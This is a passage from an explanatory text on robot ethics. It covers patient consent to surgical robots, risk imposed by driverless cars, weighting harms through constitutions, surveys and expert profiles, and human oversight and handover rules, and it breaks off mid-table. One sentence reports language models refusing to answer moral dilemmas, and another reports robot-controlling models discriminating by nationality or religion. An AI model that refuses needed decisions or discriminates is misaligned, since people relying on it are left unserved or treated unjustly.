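Robots complicate all three conditions for valid consent: the person must know enough about what they are agreeing to, be capable of deciding, and be free to refuse.

Courts often decide how much a doctor must disclose by asking what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. *Reasonable Persons, Autonomous Persons, and Lady Hale* (2020) argues that this test cannot settle which risks to mention, because the idea of a reasonable person has too little content. The problem is worse with a new kind of machine, because patients have not yet formed habits about what to ask.

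A more useful test is whether the robot's best choice at a given step depends on how the patient values the outcomes. The nerves that control erections run close beside the prostate. When a surgeon removes a cancerous prostate, cutting wide of the tumour may remove more of the cancer but is more likely to damage these nerves. A robot that chooses where to cut must weigh the risk of the cancer returning against the risk of impotence, and the patient should know this and have a say in it. If the robot also chooses how tightly to pull each stitch, the patient only needs to know that its stitches hold, because every patient wants the same thing from a stitch. For every step, though, the patient should be able to find out whether the robot or the surgeon decides, and who can stop the robot.

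A doctor should ask a patient for consent again before a software update changes how their implant weighs one harm against another, for example by lengthening the delay before a defibrillator acts. An update that fixes a fault without changing this weighing needs no new consent.

Capacity means being able to understand a decision, weigh it and communicate a choice, and people can lose it and regain it within an hour. Low blood glucose can confuse someone so badly that she tells her insulin pump to deliver more insulin when she needs sugar. The pump should then keep to limits she agreed to when she was well, which it can do because a low reading is good evidence that she may be confused. A care robot has no similar reading to help it judge whether a resident who refuses a bath is confused.

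Consent is free only if the person has a realistic alternative. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) makes this a condition of consent to a care home's rules, since asking for consent is otherwise a form of coercion. A patient whose illness has only one treatment can still validly consent to it, because nobody has taken the other options away. But if a hospital stops training surgeons to operate by hand, it removes an alternative that its patients used to have. Their consent to robotic surgery is then weaker evidence that they are better off with it, though they may still be.

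### Fifty surgical patients

Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 adults who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. "Semi-autonomous" here means the robot performs some actions without the surgeon controlling them. The interviews ran from April to July 2025 and usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

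Of those surveyed, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have an operation involving a robot. The share fell to 43% if the robot controlled the instruments (the paper's abstract gives 46%) and to 14% if it made decisions that could leave them disabled. So at least five of the people who were highly willing to have the operation were less willing to let the robot control the instruments. A consent form that covered only the operation as a whole would not record this difference.

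Wu and colleagues found four themes in the answers. Patients wanted a thorough consent process so that they could decide for themselves, and some compared the robot to a trainee, whose role in an operation they would also expect to be told about. They saw new risks, such as glitches, power cuts, hacking and poorly trained teams. They relied on their surgeon, and all of them expected the surgeon to be in the room. They worried that surgeons who depended on robots would lose the skill to take over. They also expected benefits, including steadier movements and less tired surgeons. The table lists some of the information they said they would need.

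| Information | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the robot will be used | 98% |
| Risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| What kind of control the robot will have | 78% |
| How autonomous the robot will be | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
| Alternatives to the robot | 74% |
| How often this robot has done the operation | 70% |
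| What the surgeon or hospital paid the robot's maker | 22% |

About a quarter of patients did not ask how autonomous the robot would be, so a surgeon could briefly tell everyone who does what and offer more detail to those who want it. Patients also did not want to be among the first people a robot operated on, but a hospital cannot grant that wish to everyone because every robot has a first patient. It can only tell patients when they would be among the first and accept their decision if they refuse.

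The study recruited patients by email from one hospital, and fewer than a tenth of those approached took part. The participants were imagining an operation, not deciding whether to have one. The interviewers began by describing several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, which may have made participants more willing to accept it and probably helped to produce the fourth theme. The list of what patients want to know is more reliable than the 56% figure, because hearing about the benefits gave them little reason to ask for more information.

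### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors may generally treat an unconscious patient if the treatment cannot wait and they don't know of any refusal. The usual justification is hypothetical consent, meaning that the patient would agree if she could. *Modeling Hypothetical Consent* (Wennberg, 2003) traces such arguments from 17th-century political philosophy to debates about medical paternalism and recent court opinions.

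The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. He is right, but the objection matters little here, because the doctor is trying to treat the patient as the patient would want, not to enforce a bargain. A guess about what the patient would say is the best evidence she has.

A rescue robot should therefore start with what it can learn about the patient, such as a card refusing blood transfusions, and rely on what most people want only if it finds nothing. If it can search her medical records in a few seconds, it should do so before restarting her heart. If the search takes five minutes, it should begin treatment while it searches, because it can stop if it finds a refusal but cannot revive her if it waits and finds none.

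The permission covers only treatment that cannot wait. A robot repairing a burst artery should leave a harmless cyst alone, since the patient can decide about that when she wakes. Nor does assuming that a patient would consent to surgery justify assuming that she would consent to an untested machine. Many of the Vanderbilt patients would have refused to go first, so an experimental robot should operate on an unconscious patient only if waiting for a surgeon would be more dangerous.

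### Pedestrians and driverless cars

A passenger agrees to ride in a driverless taxi by ordering one, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of it has not agreed to the risk, and nobody could ask every pedestrian in a city. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff begin their 2012 survey of the philosophical literature on imposing risk with this difficulty. Philosophers call it the problem of paralysis, because nobody could do anything if each person could veto any risk to themselves.

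*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep a right against risk without this result. One is to count a risk as violating the right only above some threshold, which resembles a risk ceiling. The other is to let other considerations override the right, as Hansson does. If we drop the right altogether and rely on cost-benefit analysis, a few people may bear the danger for everyone else's gain, which is the fault HSE found. Hayenhjelm and Wolff report that contractualism is the main attempt to avoid both problems, but that philosophers have struggled to state it precisely, especially for new risks that affect huge numbers of people.

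Some philosophers think that exposing someone to risk can wrong them even if nothing happens to them. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, John Oberdiek holds that a drunk driver wrongs a woman he almost hits by setting back her interest in autonomy, though she suffers neither injury nor distress. If Oberdiek is right, a taxi company owes pedestrians a justification for putting them at risk, even after a year without a crash.

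Kim and colleagues set a much lower standard. In their example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking could cause a collision, but the driver can rationally believe it will not, so braking does not violate the autonomy of the person in the car behind. Not braking is certain to kill or badly injure the pedestrian, so it violates her autonomy. The driver should clearly brake, but the test is too lenient. Kim and colleagues hold that braking passes even if a safe outcome is improbable, and by that standard a company could expose a pedestrian to a 90% chance of death without violating her autonomy.

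Three things could replace the pedestrian's actual consent. The first is tacit consent, which a person gives by acting rather than by saying so. John Locke thought that merely travelling on the highway was tacit consent to a government's authority. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Hume's reply applies to the pedestrian, who cannot get to the shops without crossing the road. Tacit consent works for the boxer because he could easily have stayed out of the ring and everyone knows that stepping into it means agreeing to be hit.

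Hypothetical consent is a stronger argument, because a pedestrian has good reason to accept self-driving cars that injure far fewer people than human drivers do. But unlike an unconscious patient, she can answer for herself and may refuse. Telling her that she would agree if she were reasonable amounts to dismissing her refusal. The argument can show that imposing the risk is reasonable, but not that she has consented to it.

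The third substitute is a democratic decision. Hutler and colleagues see the choice of which trade-offs a robot may make as a political question, like the trade-offs in public health policy. They want democratic institutions to settle it after research into what the people affected need and value. But people who lose a vote have not consented to the result, and the vote leaves out children and visitors, who also cross roads. A majority of car users could also vote to put cyclists at greater risk.

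Even so, a democratic decision gives pedestrians a share of control over the risk and a chance to reverse the decision, which the other two substitutes do not. Its value depends on how it is made. In Arizona, where Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, the governor had opened the roads to such tests by executive order. A city council that held hearings, published crash records and had to renew the permit every two years would have a much better claim to be acting for pedestrians.

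### A walk that may end in a fall

An older man who lives with a care robot wants to take a steep walk. He is competent and knows he might fall. Asimov's First Law would require the robot to stop him.

The philosopher Tom Sorell argues against this in The Conversation. Much assistive technology is meant to let older people live by their own choices for longer, like any other competent adult. Falling is an everyday hazard after 65, and someone can rationally prefer living with the after-effects of a fall to being constantly monitored. A robot whose main purpose is to support independence has to accommodate some risk-taking. Sorell thinks that as long as only minor injury results, robots and relatives should respect the decision by neither preventing the walk nor telling other people about it.

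The restriction to minor injury is hard to apply, because nobody knows beforehand how bad a fall will be. Suppose one walk in 50 ends in a fall and one fall in 20 breaks a hip. The chance of a broken hip is then 1 in 1,000 for a single walk, but about 31% over a year of daily walks. The restriction also seems too strict for competent adults, who have the same right at 80 as at 40 to climb mountains or refuse life-saving operations.

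The robot would do better to make sure he understands the risk. It could mention that the path is icy, or tell him the risk over a year, which he may never have worked out. Then it should let him go. If he falls and cannot answer, he is in the same position as the unconscious patient, and the robot should call an ambulance unless he has told it not to.

### The medication reminder

In *Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe programming Nao, a small humanoid robot, to bring patients their medicine, remind them to take it, and email an overseer, usually a doctor, if a refusal becomes serious. The robot balances the duties to prevent harm, provide benefit and respect the patient's autonomy.

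The Andersons used a program to find a rule for balancing these duties. They described dilemmas as sets of scores and supplied the answers they believed ethicists agreed on, and the program searched for a rule that fitted. Their first test was about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade them. Only 18 combinations of scores were possible. The program learned from four of them, and its rule gave the accepted answer for the other 14.

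Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a later rule for deciding when to report a refusal. Preventing harm and respecting autonomy each score from −1 to +1, and benefit scores from −2 to +2. For each duty, the robot subtracts the score for staying silent from the score for reporting. Call the differences *H* for harm prevention, *B* for benefit and *A* for autonomy. The robot reports if any of these is true:

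- *H* ≥ 1
- *B* ≥ 3
- *H* ≥ −1, *B* ≥ −3 and *A* ≥ −1

Reporting usually scores −1 for autonomy and staying silent scores +1, so *A* is −2 and the third condition is not met. The result then depends on what the patient stands to lose.

| If the patient misses the dose | *H* | *B* | *A* | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly less comfortable | 0 | 2 | −2 | Stays silent |
| Loses a large benefit | 0 | 4 | −2 | Reports |
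| Comes to harm | 2 | 0 | −2 | Reports |

The third condition, which covers cases where reporting reduces autonomy only slightly, is so loose that it holds even if a report would achieve nothing and reduce autonomy by one point. The program makes its rule only as specific as the training cases require, so it can give strange answers in cases it wasn't trained on.

The scores change with time. The doctor enters when the dose is due, how much harm or lost benefit could follow from missing it, and how many hours that would take. Suppose missing a noon dose would do its full harm by four o'clock, and the scores change steadily. By two o'clock, reporting would score 0.5 for preventing harm and silence −0.5, so *H* reaches 1 and the robot sends its email two hours before the full harm would occur.

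The Andersons also imagine a more capable robot in a care home. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this because only his comfort is at stake. When he is close to serious pain without it, the robot reminds him again, but he ignores it. The robot explains the problem, gets no answer, and then tells a nurse. Slides posted by Internet2 (2017), an American research network, show a version with seven duties and six actions, in which a reminder leaves the autonomy score unchanged, a warning lowers it by one point and a report lowers it by two.

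In the original rule, as Hooker and Kim quote it, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if the decision "isn't fully autonomous", for instance because the patient is in pain or does not understand the situation. The Nao version drops this condition. The patient is assumed to be a competent adult, but the robot still challenges the refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm. A robot that followed this rule would give no privacy to the man who wants his steep walk.

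Putting the condition back would create a different problem. Hutler and colleagues support the Andersons' general method but doubt that a robot should judge whether a patient's decision is autonomous, let alone challenge it. A rule that suits an experienced nurse may not suit a machine with a much poorer grasp of what matters in a situation. They are more comfortable with software that advises a human health worker on these questions.

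The objection is sound, but a robot that makes no judgment still has to respond when a patient refuses a dose. Always accepting the refusal may leave a patient with dementia without heart medicine for a week, while always reporting it violates the privacy of competent patients. Hooker and Kim suggest asking the patient on admission. If he agrees that the robot may tell a nurse about missed doses, and understands what will follow, a report respects his autonomy. The nurse can then judge his state of mind, and the robot only has to know what he agreed to.

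Hooker and Kim go further and argue that even a report made without the patient's consent doesn't violate his autonomy unless it stops him from doing something he planned to do. This view of autonomy seems too narrow. If a man wants to keep his medical decisions from his family and the robot emails his daughter about them, he has lost control of something important, even if she does nothing.

Their objection to scoring autonomy in points is stronger. They imagine a company that gives false evidence against an innocent manager because sending her to prison will please the media and raise its share price. If the scheme benefits 10,000 shareholders by one point each, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to prevent it. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough, even though the company does the same thing to her. Using consent as a filter avoids this problem because no number of shareholders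 can consent on her behalf.

### Settings the user can change

If a patient can choose how a surgical robot weighs the risk of cancer against the risk of impotence, a car's owner might expect a similar choice. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor have proposed an "ethical knob" for self-driving cars, which the passenger could turn from altruistic through impartial to selfish. The idea is attractive because passengers would have chosen the risks they run.

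The knob also affects the risk to people who did not choose its setting. On the narrow road, the close path gave the cyclist an 8-in-100-million chance of dying and the passenger a 1-in-100-million chance. On a selfish setting, the vehicle would take the very close path, which lowers the passenger's risk to 0 and raises the cyclist's to 10 in 100 million. The passenger's consent covers her own risk but not the 2-in-100-million increase in the cyclist's.

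Selfish settings can also leave the people who choose them worse off. Suppose everyone's yearly risk of death is 10 in a million when all cars are impartial. An owner who switches to a selfish setting lowers their own risk by 1, but their risk rises by 3 if everyone else switches. Each owner does better by switching, whatever the others do, but if all of them switch, everyone's risk is 12 in a million. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use this kind of situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, to argue for one mandatory setting.

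The argument still allows some choices. A passenger could turn the knob the other way and take the wide path, which raises her own risk from 1 to 4 and lowers the cyclist's from 8 to 6. The total rises from 9 to 10, so a car that minimised expected harm would not do this unless she asked. But she has volunteered for the extra risk, and the cyclist has no complaint. A knob that only let a passenger shift risk onto herself would be acceptable if she were alone in the car, but a father should not be able to volunteer his daughter for extra risk.

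The answer to Thoma's question of whether a machine should act for its user or for regulators therefore depends on the setting. Patients should have wide freedom over devices that endanger no one else, and a dying patient may ask a doctor to switch off a defibrillator's shocks. Few settings affect only the user, however. A woman who accepts more episodes of low glucose from her insulin pump in return for a better average puts other people at risk if she drives. The pump could use a higher glucose target while she drives and return to her own setting when she parks.

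## Where a robot's weights come from: rules, surveys and expert examples

A user can reasonably set the weights for a device that endangers only herself, but the weights for most robots need another source. Suppose a care robot sees an old man losing his balance at the top of the stairs. It can grab him, which is certain to break his arm, or let him try to steady himself, with a 2% chance that he falls and dies. To minimize expected harm, the robot should grab him only if a broken arm is less than a fiftieth as bad as a death. Designers have looked for the relative weights of such harms in written rules, public opinion and the decisions of experts.

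### Robot constitutions

Many newer robots use a language model to interpret commands and plan what to do. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers add to the model's instructions. Before the robot acts, its software can use the model to check whether the planned action would break any rules. Anyone can read these rules and argue about them, unlike the preferences a model picks up in training.

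Google DeepMind researchers wrote an early robot constitution by hand, so it covered only the dangers they had thought of. In the company's ASIMOV work, a language model writes the rules. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) describes a version based on science fiction. The model recalled 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books, listed the moments when a machine made an important decision, and wrote more than 13,000 rules that would have prevented the bad decisions. To assemble a constitution, a program goes through the rules one at a time, dropping any that the model labels unethical and keeping the more important of any two that overlap. Only about 6% of the rules remain.

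The model can also amend a rule by listing the ethical problems it might cause and rewriting it. One rule, drawn from the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, banned violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. The model listed the exception as a loophole, and after five amendments the rule also banned self-defence that posed "any risk of harm to a human". This closes the loophole but prevents the robot from comparing harms. If someone attacked a robot while it was carrying a patient downstairs, the robot could not risk bruising the attacker, even to avoid dropping the patient.

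### Fifty-one questions from science fiction

The same process produced the science-fiction half of the dilemmas in the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of safety tests for robots. For each moment, the model described the situation, the machine's decision and several alternatives, some good and some bad. In one question, based on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a ship's computer has killed one astronaut and must decide whether to let the other back in.

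The full set has 9,056 questions, but people labelled the answers to only 51 of them. Three people judged whether each of the 264 answers was desirable. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed, and the model is correct when its verdict matches theirs. The table gives the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, with some of the constitutions the researchers tried.

| Constitution | Answers judged correctly |
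|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| One sentence: do what is best for humanity | 91.0% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% |
| Hippocratic oath | 93.7% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% |

The decisions that the machines made in the original stories matched people's judgments only 21.2% of the time.

The rise from 79.4% to 95.8% overstates what a good constitution adds. The model was asked whether an answer was desirable when it had no constitution, but whether the answer broke the rules when it had one, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is usually an easier question. A constitution of one vague sentence produced most of the gain. The best constitution beat that sentence by nine answers out of 189, and some of its lead may be luck because the researchers tried 182 constitutions. The 128 amended rules, which are as long as a short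 novel, beat the sentence by one answer.

A bigger limitation is that counting only unanimous answers removes the cases where people disagree, which are the ones that need careful weighing. Nobody needs a ratio of harms to know that the computer should let the astronaut in. For the man on the stairs, the First Law forbids both breaking his arm and letting him fall, and "do what is best for humanity" doesn't settle the choice either. A constitution could include a ratio, but its author would need to get the number elsewhere.

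### Judging the situation

Newer versions of the benchmark test other skills. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, which has no dilemmas. One part contains 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could alert her. The model has to identify the most likely injury, rate its severity, and predict how the robot's action would change the danger.

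Three leading models of the time averaged 92.3% accuracy at naming the most likely injury. The top scores were lower for predicting an action's effect (74%) and for judging how severe the most likely injury would be after the action (66%). Newer models may do better, but a robot needs these predictions to weigh harms. Even with the right ratio, a robot will choose badly if it misjudges how hard it can safely grab someone.

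The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. It measures whether a model will refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots need safety measures that take account of context. Older robots could shut down at preset limits because engineers could foresee most of the risks. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the circumstances, but few physical actions are always dangerous. George Pappas, the senior author, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand (Penn Engineering, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, 2026). The researchers recommend clearer constitutions,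 safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that shows when an action is safe.

The argument is convincing because no list of rules could name every dangerous combination of object, person and place. But in the hot-water case, context changes only the probability of a burn. The burn is equally bad in both situations, so its weight stays the same. A robot that understood everything about the man, the stairs and its own grip would still need to know how bad a broken arm is compared with a death.

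### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of what the public wants from such machines is the Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues ran online and published in 2018. It showed people a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups the car should kill. The survey collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026).

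The scenarios varied nine factors. Six described the possible victims: their number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. As *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains, the score for each factor is a difference between two probabilities. If people spared the young 70% of the time and the old 30%, the age score would be 0.4.

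The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. People also tended to spare women over men, fit people over large ones, and those of high status over those of low status. Countries fell into three broad clusters with different preferences. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in the cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The participants were volunteers, and young men were over-represented.

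None of this helps with the man on the stairs, because every outcome in the survey was a certain death. Health economists use a different kind of question, called a standard gamble. They might ask someone to choose between a certain broken arm and a treatment that would prevent it but might kill them, then vary the risk until the person finds the two equally bad. If they do so at a 0.5% risk of death, a broken arm is 1/200 as bad as death for that person, and using that weight, the robot should grab the man.

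Britain's transport ministry, which has drawn on surveys of this kind, values preventing a serious road injury at roughly a tenth of preventing a death. At that ratio, the robot should not grab the man. But "serious" covers injuries from a broken arm to paralysis, so a broken arm alone should count for much less than a tenth of a death. The survey answers also depend on how well people understand small probabilities, and many people understand them poorly.

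### Language models take the survey

Since language models now control some robots, researchers have tested how they answer the Moral Machine's dilemmas. An early test, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), found that four models mostly favored the same choices as people but were more uncompromising. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the preferences of such models as almost deterministic. This matters when one model runs many machines. If 60% of people would spare the younger of two pedestrians, a fleet that always did so would act as if everyone agreed.

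Later tests covered many more models. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models and found that the proprietary ones, and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters, came fairly close to human preferences. Takemoto (2026) tested 75 configurations, most of them on 10,000 dilemmas each, and measured each model's distance from the human average by treating the nine scores as coordinates. On average, this distance was about 21% smaller for a model ten times larger. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

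Takemoto treats a smaller distance from the human average as better moral judgment and suggests that larger models would be more reliable where safety is critical. That does not follow, because the human average includes a preference for saving fit and high-status people. A model that ignored status would be further from the average but more just on that point. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models on similar dilemmas. It is more careful, presenting its results as a description of what models do, not of what is right.

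*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer the dilemmas when first tested. A chatbot can refuse without hurting anyone, but a car whose brakes have failed will hit someone whether or not its software gives an answer.

### When the public is unjust

The main objection to using such surveys is that popular preferences can be unjust. Participants in the Moral Machine were less likely to spare a homeless person than an executive, and spared dogs slightly more often than criminals. Germany prohibits driverless cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics, whatever the public prefers. Models can also learn prejudices from what people write. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes a study in which every model tested for controlling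 robots was prone to discriminate when given personal information such as nationality or religion.

Awad and colleagues argued that officials should know what the public thinks, because they will have to explain any rule that departs from it. They did not propose that cars should obey the survey. A designer could also discard the unjust preferences and keep the rest. Removing age, sex, fitness and status leaves five of the nine factors. Most designers would have chosen to spare people over pets and more people over fewer without the survey, so it is most useful on the other three, such as whether to favour passengers or pedestrians. But the designer needs a principle from outside the survey to decide which preferences are unjust.

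The objection has less force against the standard gamble, which asks people how much risk they would accept to save, for example, their own arm, and doesn't ask them to rank anyone else's life. An average of their answers can still be wrong for particular people, since a violinist may dread a broken arm far more than most people do.

### Medics who disagree

Experts can also supply the weights. The Andersons had their medication robot learn its rule from cases on which they believed ethicists agreed. In the Moment, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2022, deals with cases where experts disagree. Its main setting is triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties for the available medics. Good medics may disagree about whether to start with the most badly wounded or with those most likely to live.

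There is no agreed right answer to score the software against, so the programme measures how closely its decisions match those of a particular trusted person. Researchers give medics a set of scenarios and use each medic's choices to build a profile of attributes, such as willingness to take risks. They then adjust the software to fit a profile. In the planned evaluation, a medical professional reviews decisions made by people and by software, without being told which are which, and says whom they would trust to decide for them.

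Brian Hu and colleagues at Kitware, one of the contractors, published an early result in 2024. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, the idea that people who caused the harm should get lower priority. They described an attribute to language models and asked them to decide as someone with a high or low level of that attribute would. The models' choices shifted towards the requested level without retraining, and combining several answers in a weighted vote improved the match. This shows that a designer can steer a model towards one expert's style, at least in written scenarios. Real triage also involves noise, missing information and casualties whose condition changes.

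The same approach could supply a ratio for the care robot. If a trusted nurse would grab the man when his chance of dying is 2% but not when it is 0.5%, her choices imply that a broken arm is between 1/200 and 1/50 as bad as a death. More cases with risks between those two would narrow the range.

Matching one expert at a time avoids a problem with averaging several experts. Suppose a medic can treat only one of three casualties, each scored out of 10 on two measures.

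| Casualty | Urgency | Chance of survival if treated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

A medic who considers only urgency treats A, and one who considers only the chance of survival treats B. A program that gives both measures equal weight treats C, whom neither medic would choose. That may be a good compromise, but the program's designers can no longer claim that it does what a trusted medic would do.

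If the program copies one medic instead, someone has to choose which one. A casualty's treatment already depends on which medic arrives, but a program could apply one medic's priorities at every site. A medic's trust in the program also doesn't show that the program is right, since a medic who underestimates women's pain may trust a program that does the same.

Hutler and colleagues have a more general doubt about teaching robots with examples. Children learn from examples because they can eventually grasp the principles behind them, whereas a robot may draw the wrong lesson from a dilemma meant for adults. They compare robots to search-and-rescue dogs. A trainer might teach a dog to save children first, but the dog should not decide whose life has priority. In 2023, they doubted that robots had a better sense of what matters morally than dogs do. That comparison now looks dated, since models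 can name the most likely injury in most written scenarios. But their worry about wrong lessons still applies to triage, because a medic's choices may reflect things the scenario leaves out, such as her confidence in her own manual skill.

### Putting the weights to a vote

Hutler and colleagues, who want democratic institutions to settle trade-offs like these, expect a range of policies to be permissible, so ethics alone will not determine which to use. For example, hardly anyone would say a broken arm is half as bad as a death, or a millionth as bad, but reasonable people could defend 1/500 or 1/20. The robot should grab the man if the ratio is 1/500 but not if it is 1/20.

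Not every such choice needs a vote. The arm and the life at risk on the stairs belong to the same man, so if he has told the robot which risk he prefers, his answer should override any official ratio. A public decision is needed when people have not stated a preference, or when protecting one person endangers another. Even then, a vote should choose only among policies that respect everyone's basic rights, because a majority might prefer to save executives over homeless people.

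A legislature also cannot vote on every number in a robot's program. Germany's parliament left open how much risk a car may shift from a cyclist to its passenger, so the manufacturer's engineers will decide that unless the law does. Parliament could set a few more of the most important numbers, such as how many serious injuries count as much as one death, and leave engineers and doctors to estimate how likely each injury is.

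The American system for allocating donated lungs shows how a public body can set and revise such weights. Since March 2023, it has ranked patients by a score out of 100, with up to 25 points for urgency, 25 for expected survival after the transplant, 20 for being a child, and the rest for factors such as blood type and distance from the donor. The national transplant network, which works under government contract, asked patients, doctors and the public about the weights before adopting them. Within months, the network found in its data that patients with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than they should, and it changed the points for blood type in September 2023.

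Patients could see those weights and object to them, and the network corrected a mistake after it showed up in the results. A manufacturer that keeps its robot's weights secret gives the public none of these safeguards, even if it chose the weights well. Strict democrats may still find the network's process inadequate, because no electorate voted on the weights.

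## Human oversight in medicine and other high-stakes work

The lung network could correct its weights because people checked the results. Robots need checking too, because a robot with well-chosen weights can still mistake a bile duct for an artery. Human oversight includes any arrangement in which people approve, watch, stop or later review a robot's actions.

Under approval, the robot proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Under watching, the robot acts on its own while a person follows its work and can stop it. Under review, the robot acts first and a person later examines what it did. Engineers often say that approval puts a human "in the loop" and watching puts one "on the loop".

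Requiring a person to approve each of the robot's actions can protect the current patient, but it delays every action. Having a person watch the robot causes no delay, but it helps only if that person notices a mistake in time to stop it. A review afterward usually comes too late to help that patient and mainly protects later ones.

Designers can combine these forms. İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, asked ten doctors, nurses and engineers about a conceptual miniature robot that would operate inside the womb. The robot would navigate by itself while a physician watched and could pause, redirect or withdraw it. It would need explicit approval before any irreversible step, such as cutting out a polyp. The experts considered physician supervision essential, though their briefing had already described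 the robot as supervised.

Requiring approval for irreversible steps makes sense, because being able to stop the robot doesn't help once it has made the cut. But a movement that can be reversed can still cause permanent damage. If the robot pushed through the wall of the womb while navigating, withdrawing it would not undo the injury. Whether a movement needs approval should therefore depend on the worst result it could plausibly have.

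### When a robot should hand over

In a handover, the robot passes a decision or the controls to a person. This is worthwhile when the person is expected to prevent more harm than the delay and the person's own errors would cause.

Let *p* be the probability that the robot's choice is wrong, *M* the harm of a wrong choice, and *D* the harm caused by the delay. Let *c* be the chance that the person would correct a wrong choice, and *e* the chance that the person would replace a right choice with a wrong one. On average, handing over prevents a harm of *p* × *c* × *M*. It causes a harm of *D* from the delay and (1 − *p*) × *e* × *M* from right choices that the person spoils. The robot should therefore hand over when

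*pcM* > *D* + (1 − *p*)*eM*

Suppose a robot operating on an injured spleen finds a bleeding vessel. It can seal the vessel or ask the surgeon, who needs 20 seconds to make sense of the picture and then must decide quickly. In a second case, the robot has planned an operation for the next morning, and the surgeon has all evening to check the plan. A wrong choice scores 100 for harm in both cases.

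| | Bleeding vessel | Plan for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the robot is wrong (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the surgeon corrects a wrong choice (*c*) | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that the surgeon spoils a right choice (*e*) | 5% | 1% |
| Harm from delay (*D*) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm prevented | 3 | 8 |
| Expected harm caused | 6.5 | 1 |

The robot should seal the bleeding vessel itself but submit the plan for approval. Like an action threshold, the rule gives a probability, in this case the robot's chance of being wrong, above which it should hand the decision to a human. With these figures, that probability is 20% for the vessel and about 1.4% for the plan.

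A robot can often make a handover safer by doing something harmless first. If it can press on the vessel while the surgeon studies the picture, the delay might add a harm of only 0.2 instead of 2. With more time, the surgeon might correct 60% of wrong choices and reverse only 2% of right ones. Handing over would then prevent a harm of 6 and cause a harm of 2, so the robot should press on the vessel and ask the surgeon to decide.

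*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that suctions blood with one arm and seals tissue with the other. In tests on seven injuries to spleens outside the body, it covered an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface, which would leave a person to deal with the rest. The paper calls human supervision a necessary intermediate step, but it also justifies the project on the grounds that timely treatment is not always available. If no surgeon can reach the patient in time, there may be no one to supervise the robot either.

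A surgeon could supervise from a distance, but that adds to the delay. When surgeons operated on live pigs with remote-controlled humanoid robots, the robots lagged behind the surgeons' hand movements, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*.

Hutler and colleagues would divide the work by type of decision, leaving to people any task whose ethical complexities a robot cannot handle. This rule is sensible for planning an operation, but during one, a robot may face such a decision when no person can answer in time, so its designers still have to specify what it should do.

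### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgeons and engineers grade surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5. The table combines the descriptions in *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) and *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022).

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Performs the whole operation |
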